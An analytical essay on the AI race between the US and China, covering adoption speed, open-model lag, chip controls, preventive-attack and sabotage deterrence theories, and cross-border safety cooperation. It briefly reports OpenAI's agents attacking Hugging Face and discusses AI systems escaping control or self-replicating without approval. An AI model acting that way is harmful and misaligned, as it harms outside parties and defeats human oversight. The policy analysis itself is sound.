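Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They argue that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that many of the limits on its power come from laws, habits and institutions, so a model cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

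In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on the same argument, Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some people adopt the product early, and eventually organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

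Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, meaning that people have access to a product, from diffusion. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Headlines saying that most doctors use AI are accurate, but the total includes doctors who use it to transcribe their notes.

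*Lab vs. Life*, an article on the blog Second Thoughts, gives a reason why people who follow AI closely may expect change to come faster than it does. It argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), the less it resembles the complicated work that professionals do. A model can therefore score very well on benchmarks long before it has much effect.

### Adoption in 2026, and whether agents will speed it up

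These adoption figures predate the boom in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attribute its rise to coding and agentic work. Firms were evidently adopting AI for software very quickly. But revenue measures what customers spend, and software is probably the easiest industry for AI to enter, because the work is already digital, tests quickly show whether a program runs, and programmers rarely need permission to try a new tool.

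Armed forces have also gained access to AI faster than they have changed how they work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff. A strategy it issued the following month called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This is very fast deployment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Whether it becomes diffusion depends on the slower changes that Horowitz describes, such as changes to who may approve a plan.

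Some people expect agents to remove much of the delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could use much like a new employee, without redesigning its business around a tool. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. Agents could also do part of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting a new system to old databases.

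Suppose an insurer needs 24 months of programming to automate its claims, then 12 months for regulators to approve the new process and for staff to learn it. If agents cut the programming to one month, the whole change takes 13 months instead of 36, but making the agents ten times faster again would save less than another month. Agents could therefore speed up adoption a great deal before reaching the limits that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from Narayanan and Kapoor, "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change". These limits can change, since a government at war can waive approvals that take a year in peacetime, so peacetime figures may make military adoption look slower than it would be in a crisis.

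Agents also have to be reliable. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Reliability affects how much of an agent's work people have to check. If an agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and the mistakes could be anywhere, someone has to check all 1,000, but if it always fails on the same unusual type of claim, they only have to check that type.

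*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this would not make AI like earlier technologies. The reply is right that a slow start does not guarantee a slow finish. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near this. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads make that judgement look less reliable. But even if AI improves itself quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to slow its effects on the world.

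### How far behind are the followers?

If adoption takes years, a lead of a few months in the models themselves should matter little for economic growth. It could still matter for uses that need little adoption, so the length of leads is important. Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so people often use the comparison to estimate China's lag. It is a fair proxy for the spring of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, so the leading Chinese developers were not obviously keeping much better models closed.

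Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the most capable models. When it repeated the comparison in May 2026, the lag had averaged four months since January, equivalent to 8 points on the index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data, and found that it had narrowed over two years.

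AISI's own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), concern cyber operations. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on that network than a model seven months older.

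AISI puts less weight on the networks because it has fewer of them. The networks also have no defenders trying to throw the intruder out. But a state that wanted to use AI against a rival would need it to carry out whole operations, so the larger gap is more relevant if the difference between the two kinds of test is real. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar figure from October 2026, when Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

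| Measured by | Date | What it measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General capability, from external data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

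The American government has also measured the gap between American and Chinese models, though not always in months. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best.

All these figures are rough. *How far behind are open models?*, another LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that can degrade their performance. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because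 it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The lag also changes with every major release. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, open models took over a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but did not fully catch up with it. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

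### What four months are worth

The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *m* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). With a four-month lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, but only 1.12 if it doubles every two years. Suppose the leader's model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The follower's model can complete tasks that take 8 hours in the first case and a little over 14 in the second. If breaking into a rival's supply network takes 12 hours of skilled work, only the leader can do it in the first case, but both can in the second.

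A lag in months is also backward-looking, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

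A lead is useful only if it lasts longer than the time needed to use it. If a state needs six weeks to plan and carry out an intrusion, a lead of four months leaves it more than two months to spare. The same lead is far too short for drones that take three years to build. But if the leader stays four months ahead, the follower remains at risk even after any one advantage expires, because each new model may find flaws that the follower's models cannot yet detect.

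The follower can still do harm while it is behind. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Trailing models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that DeepSeek's weaker model can do at all, a state could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude.

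### What narrows a lead and what widens it

A follower can learn a lot from what the leader publishes. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly all large language models, including those of Google's serious competitors, now use some form of it. A follower gains even more when the leader openly releases a model's weights, because the follower can then run and adapt the model without paying to train it.

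Distillation lets a follower learn from closed models too, and saves it much of the trial and error that went into producing good answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. It trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. But distillation can't copy an ability that the leader does not offer to customers, and a follower that relied on it entirely would always be waiting for the leader's next release.

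A state could quickly close a gap with the leader by stealing its model's weights, although it would still need the chips to run the model and the knowledge to build the next one. Spies may also try to steal that knowledge. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese firms.

People also legally take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in China developed deep residual networks. One later went to Facebook in California, and the other three joined or founded Chinese start-ups.

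Developers can widen the lead by keeping their models to themselves. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release, the company was ahead for seven months. Nearly all public comparisons leave out the first three. Holding a model back also stops rivals from distilling it, but the company loses revenue and outsiders can't test the model for dangers.

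More compute also widens a lead, but less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, after training it with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 120 times fewer. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, and V3.2 scored 146.5. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other people's work. Still, unless the estimate is far off, a follower can come close to a recent model with a small fraction of the compute.

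### Have chip controls slowed China?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some of the best evidence that this hurts Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to training on Nvidia chips. Epoch's estimates are consistent with this, since none of the Chinese models they cover comes close to GPT-5 or Grok 4 in training compute.

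Critics can reply that China is only about four months behind anyway. Asia Society argues that the controls will backfire. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek and others are already adapting theirs to Chinese alternatives, and Asia Society expects a ban to speed this up and make China less dependent on American technology. Supporters answer that the Chinese government was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022 and would have continued. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because the controls also lead customers to buy from Huawei when they would have preferred Nvidia.

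Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. China's four-month lag might have been zero, or China might have been ahead. The lag might also have been the same, if Chinese developers make up for missing chips mainly by copying. Smuggling and rented computing power abroad make the effect of the controls harder to judge, because they weaken the controls in practice. If chips become a tighter constraint as training runs grow, China's lag should lengthen. Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but the measurements are too uncertain for a one-month difference to prove anything.

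The length of the lag may also be the wrong measure. Developers need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could have an equally good model but run only a tenth as many copies. Its firms and army would pay more for AI or wait longer for it. Chip controls could therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy even if they barely delay its best models. If Ding is right that power comes from diffusion, that would be a serious effect.

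## The view that racing for a lead invites attack

If chip controls work as well as their supporters hope, China's leaders may one day expect to fall far behind, with little time left to prevent it. They could then try to sabotage American AI projects, or start a war while they still thought they could win it. American leaders would face the same temptation if China were about to catch up or pull ahead. People who think racing invites attack worry about the period before anyone's lead is secure. The danger they describe would exist even if neither side wanted to conquer the other.

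### How an expected shift in power can cause war

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of the explanation is the commitment problem, which Robert Powell developed further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Because nobody can hold a rising state to its promises, its rival may launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a state from becoming stronger even though that state is not about to attack. Writers on AI often call such attacks "pre-emptive", which more strictly means striking just before an attack one believes is coming.

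Suppose states E and F dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value in each of five periods. They can divide each period's value in any way, or fight a war in which each side loses 0.5 units and the winner gets all the territory's value from then on. E would win a war today with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.0 units to E.

F is about to finish an AI project that will cut E's chance of winning to 0.2 from the second period onwards. Fighting then, with four periods left, would be worth only 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.3 to E, so F will have no reason to give E more than 0.3 over those periods. Even if F offers E the whole of the first period's value, which is 1, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to E. E attacks because fighting in the first period is worth more than that.

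F loses from this too. The war is worth 2.0 to F as well, while a peaceful split of the full 5 units could have given E 2.2 and F 2.8. F would gladly promise E its 2.2, but it would gain by breaking the promise once it was strong, and E knows this.

A smaller shift makes a deal possible. If E's chance falls only to 0.45, fighting later is worth 1.3 to E, so peace can give E as much as 2.3, which is more than E would get from attacking.

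| E's chance of winning from the second period | Value to E of fighting then | Most that peace can give E | Value to E of fighting now | What E does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Attacks |
| 0.375 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Could do either |
| 0.45 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Keeps the peace |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If E's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in four equal steps, one per period, E never has a reason to attack. Waiting one period reduces what E could gain by fighting by at most 0.8, and F can compensate E for that loss from the current period's value. People who expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armies therefore have a reason to expect less danger of war.

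If war cost each side more than 1.5, E would not attack however steeply its chances were about to fall, because fighting now would be worth less than the 1 unit that F can hand over immediately. Fearon himself argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a full-scale war between them will remain far too destructive to be worth starting, though a state might still consider a smaller attack, such as sabotage.

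### What would make leaders attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They do not try to predict the technology, and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, lists the four things that they think affect the risk:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
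- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

Conflict here includes a rival that gets stronger and then makes excessive demands without going to war.

The four factors can offset one another. A government might expect a huge shift in power and still not attack because it could delay the rival's project by only a few months. It might also be able to stop the project with little loss to itself but see no need, because it expects the rival to behave tolerably once it is ahead. A preventive attack is therefore more likely between enemies than between friends; Britain, for example, would presumably not bomb an American data centre however far behind it fell.

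Burdette and Demelash conclude that the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state's advantage will last. These beliefs about the future may be wrong. Clark thinks that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare for it, but could also persuade them to attack.

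Burdette and Demelash also think that war is unlikely in absolute terms. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion from three scenarios. In both versions, a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows its value and may be able to use it to attack with fewer losses, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a forecast. If this is right, winning the race could make the United States the more likely attacker once China was about to catch up.

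States have responded to rivals' nuclear programmes with restraint as well as attack. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but the United States never did. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. If a government bombed a rival's data centres, the rival might likewise build the next ones where they were harder to see.

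### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the threat of attack could itself keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

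Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival kept control of it. A rival in control could dominate everyone else, and a loss of control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore act before the project was finished, starting with spying and possibly moving on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. In the worst case, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

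MAIM is meant to make such attacks rare. Suppose a bid for dominance uses resources worth 2 and brings a benefit worth 10 if it succeeds. If rivals would stop it nine times out of ten, its expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and a sensible government wouldn't try. If they would stop it only seven times out of ten, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, and the government might. MAIM therefore works only if sabotage is very likely to succeed and everyone knows it.

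Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain this situation deliberately. They argue that states should make clear to one another which actions would provoke which responses, so that a small attack does not grow into a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, could reassure rivals that a project was not a bid for dominance.

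Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, had recommended such a programme for AGI in November 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would notice the programme and respond, so it would provoke the sabotage that its planners hoped to avoid by moving quickly.

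### Objections to MAIM

Many of the objections come from RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether the threat was credible and whether the resulting standoff would be stable. Mazarr repeated and extended the argument in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that superintelligence will probably emerge from a very large number of small steps, so a government would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack.

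An unclear threshold would be less of a problem if intelligence on rivals' projects were very good. Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. If a government sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary projects, such as work on better chatbots.

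In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja focused on attempts to hand AI research over to AI entirely, a more definite threshold than "superintelligence". But a developer can approach that threshold gradually. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, rose without any single step that a rival could have treated as the moment to act. A foreign government would also have to learn that share, which is much easier when the company publishes it.

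Another objection is that there may be too many targets. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for any plan to stop a country's AI development by force, but less so for Hendrycks and colleagues, who have in mind one exceptional project and would start with covert methods. They also argue that burying or hiding the largest data centres would take years and cost a great deal. But covert sabotage probably delays a project rather than ending it, and a state that expects sabotage will spread its work over more sites.

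Sabotage is also hard to attribute. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer may not know it was attacked, in which case it has no reason to be deterred. It could also blame a rival for an accident and retaliate against a state that did nothing. Clear rules about which response follows which action help with open attacks, but not much when the victim can't tell whether it was attacked.

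MAIM may also fail when AI improves abruptly, which is when its supporters most need it to work. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Each side would have a reason to hurry. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a similar argument and warns that a government might launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to stop its rival from deploying one first.

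Mazarr worries most that MAIM would turn every ambiguous report into a possible reason for war. He says it reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower had second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, so it could wait to check whether a warning was real. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to respond.

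The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would reduce this danger, because governments would have less need to guess what is happening in a rival's data centres. The inspections would also show a potential attacker where the important equipment is. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a state would consider sabotage if it were convinced that a rival was about to dominate it. It is much less clear that states could turn this into a stable arrangement, because that arrangement would depend on good intelligence about projects that each side has strong reasons to hide.

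### Making attack less useful

If leaders attack because they think an attack would work, better protection should make them less likely to try. Burdette and Demelash recommend building AI infrastructure that is dispersed, hardened and able to keep running when part of it fails. Suppose an attack on any one data centre has an 80% chance of success. A project that depends on a single site then has a 20% chance of surviving. If the project could continue from any one of four sites, and the outcomes of the attacks were independent, its chance of surviving would rise to about 59%, because the attacker would have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of destroying all four.

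In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around this idea. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they evolved. They took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave later leaders with as many options as possible. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

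Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its society as a whole. That includes defending power and water systems, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, training people for emergencies, and keeping the ability to retaliate. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The commitment problem also applies, since a state could break its promise if it thought the other was about to win.

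Resilience and MAIM work against each other. MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it, requires dangerous AI projects to remain vulnerable, while the RAND proposals would make AI projects difficult to attack. Which is better depends partly on what the data centre is used for. Protecting the computers that run hospitals and banks threatens nobody, but protecting a project that might produce a decisive weapon looks threatening to a rival, because it removes the rival's easiest way to stop the weapon. The rival could attack while the data centre is still being built, for the same reason that E attacks F in the earlier example.

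Mazarr would reply that no single project is likely to produce a decisive weapon. He expects AI to become superhuman at different times in different fields and, like others who doubt that a lead would be decisive, expects many of its benefits to take years to arrive. He also thinks that neither government currently expects a profound defeat soon. If he is right about the pace, resilience is the safer policy, and it also helps against criminals and accidents. If he is wrong, resilience would still protect a country from some attacks, but it would not let either side stop the other from finishing a project that endangered both.

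The other half of the Rideout strategy, countering AI-enabled forces, avoids part of this difficulty. An army that can shoot down large numbers of drones is less afraid of a rival that learns to coordinate them, and its defenses threaten that rival less than an AI project in a bunker would. Defenses like these reduce what the follower stands to lose when the leader pulls ahead, so the follower has less reason to attack first.

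### Whether a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should oppose the race.

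If superintelligence is decisive, it must be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, and a limited attack on it might look less dangerous to them than letting it succeed. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of conflict in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race them. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

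The lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the project's results, but preventing theft gives China more reason to use force.

A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but they expect the risk to be higher if AI improves as abruptly as it would have to for a state to gain a decisive advantage. Competition would also leave less time for work on safety, a problem that others have modelled.

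Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give the few people who commanded it enormous power over their own country. A coup could become much easier, and the United States might lose the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to defend. This is a good argument to put to citizens and legislators, but it may be less persuasive to the officials who would run the project, because they would gain the power.

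Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might race anyway. In their example, American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. But suppose that building it also carries a 15% chance of a war that would be just as bad. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, so the total risk is 23.5% and the leaders do better to hold back. Even without the risk of war, holding back would be better if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

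Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but then neither state would ever have a reason to race.) A state does better to hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. They therefore argue that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

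How sure a state must be of its rival before holding back depends heavily on the score for being at that rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman say that a state regards this as one of the worst possible outcomes, yet their table gives it 0, only 1 point less than a race in which both take part. If the score is −20 instead, the state should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too. That would require much better inspections, which might reveal more than either side could accept. While companies train their most capable models to sell them, a superintelligence project will probably not be as easy to tell apart from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman expect.

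The argument is strongest against a deliberate sprint for a decisive advantage. It applies much less to the aims of the AI Action Plan, such as exporting American AI and building more power plants, because a country can want those without expecting to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing for superintelligence. But a foreign government may not be able to tell which of the two the United States is doing.

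### Exercises and game models

Nobody has watched two nuclear powers race for AGI, so much of the evidence about how they would behave comes from a fairly small number of exercises and mathematical models. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, found that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

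*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought the government had. These results fit Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about beliefs, although people who favour aggressive policies may also be quicker to believe in first-mover advantages.

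Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind in the race regularly started military conflicts. Such a game can show that a sequence of events is possible, and it may reveal a decision that planners had not considered, but not how often real governments would do the same. The designers choose how powerful the AI is and how much each side knows about it, and the players don't face the consequences of a war.

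*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a series of mathematical games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma played once, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation to stop the technology from spreading appear only when Root includes shared dangers, such as misuse or a system that does not do what its developers intended.

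Surprisingly, repetition makes things worse. Players in many repeated games cooperate more, because each can punish the other later for cheating. One possible explanation is that a state has less reason to fear later punishment if it might gain a decisive advantage first.

A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as an invented example shows. Each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does. If any sabotage also sets off a hurried race whose expected accidents lower both states' payoffs by 2, mutual cooperation is still worth 3, but a state that commits sabotage alone gets only 2. Each state then prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If the other commits sabotage, it still does better by responding in kind,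 getting −1 instead of −2.

The change happens only if the expected loss from accidents exceeds 1, the amount a state gains by committing sabotage while the other cooperates. Both governments must also believe the loss is that large. If American leaders put it at 2 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.5, China would still prefer sabotage, and the United States, knowing this, would have no reason to cooperate.

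## The view that shared dangers justify cooperation between rivals

Many AI scientists, in China as well as in the West, think AI accidents could do enormous harm, including to countries that had no part in causing them. They conclude that rivals should work together on safety even while they compete over almost everything else. The argument doesn't depend on either government trusting the other or wishing it well, but a government that expects accidents to do it little harm has little reason to help a rival prevent them.

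### Harm that crosses borders

Other technologies have already done harm of this kind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the 1977–1978 influenza epidemic, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory. Software can spread even faster. In 2017, attackers used a tool stolen from America's National Security Agency to lock computers in about 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals.

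AI can cause harm that nobody intended, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions, and an attack over the internet can reach a company in another country just as easily. The incident is good evidence that one developer's mistake can hurt outsiders, but weak evidence that such mistakes will be catastrophic. A government might respond by improving its own cyber defences instead of cooperating with rivals. The case for cooperation is stronger for harms that a country can't keep out, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

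Suppose each of two countries has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would hurt both equally. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. A country that removes its own risk entirely still faces the other's 10%. Halving the rival's risk protects that country exactly as much as halving its own, and may be easier if the rival has neglected simple precautions.

### Scientists on both sides

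Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings between Chinese and Western scientists began in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good.

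Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others also published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Later appeals went further. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in September 2026. The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control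 the pace of frontier AI development.

Some of these proposals would require governments to give up much more than others. A red line does not restrict a developer until its systems get close to it, and work on tools for pacing does not commit anyone to slowing down. A ban on superintelligence would end the race, so a government that expects to win has much more reason to refuse it than the other two.

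### Why competition cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of the problem. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

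A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

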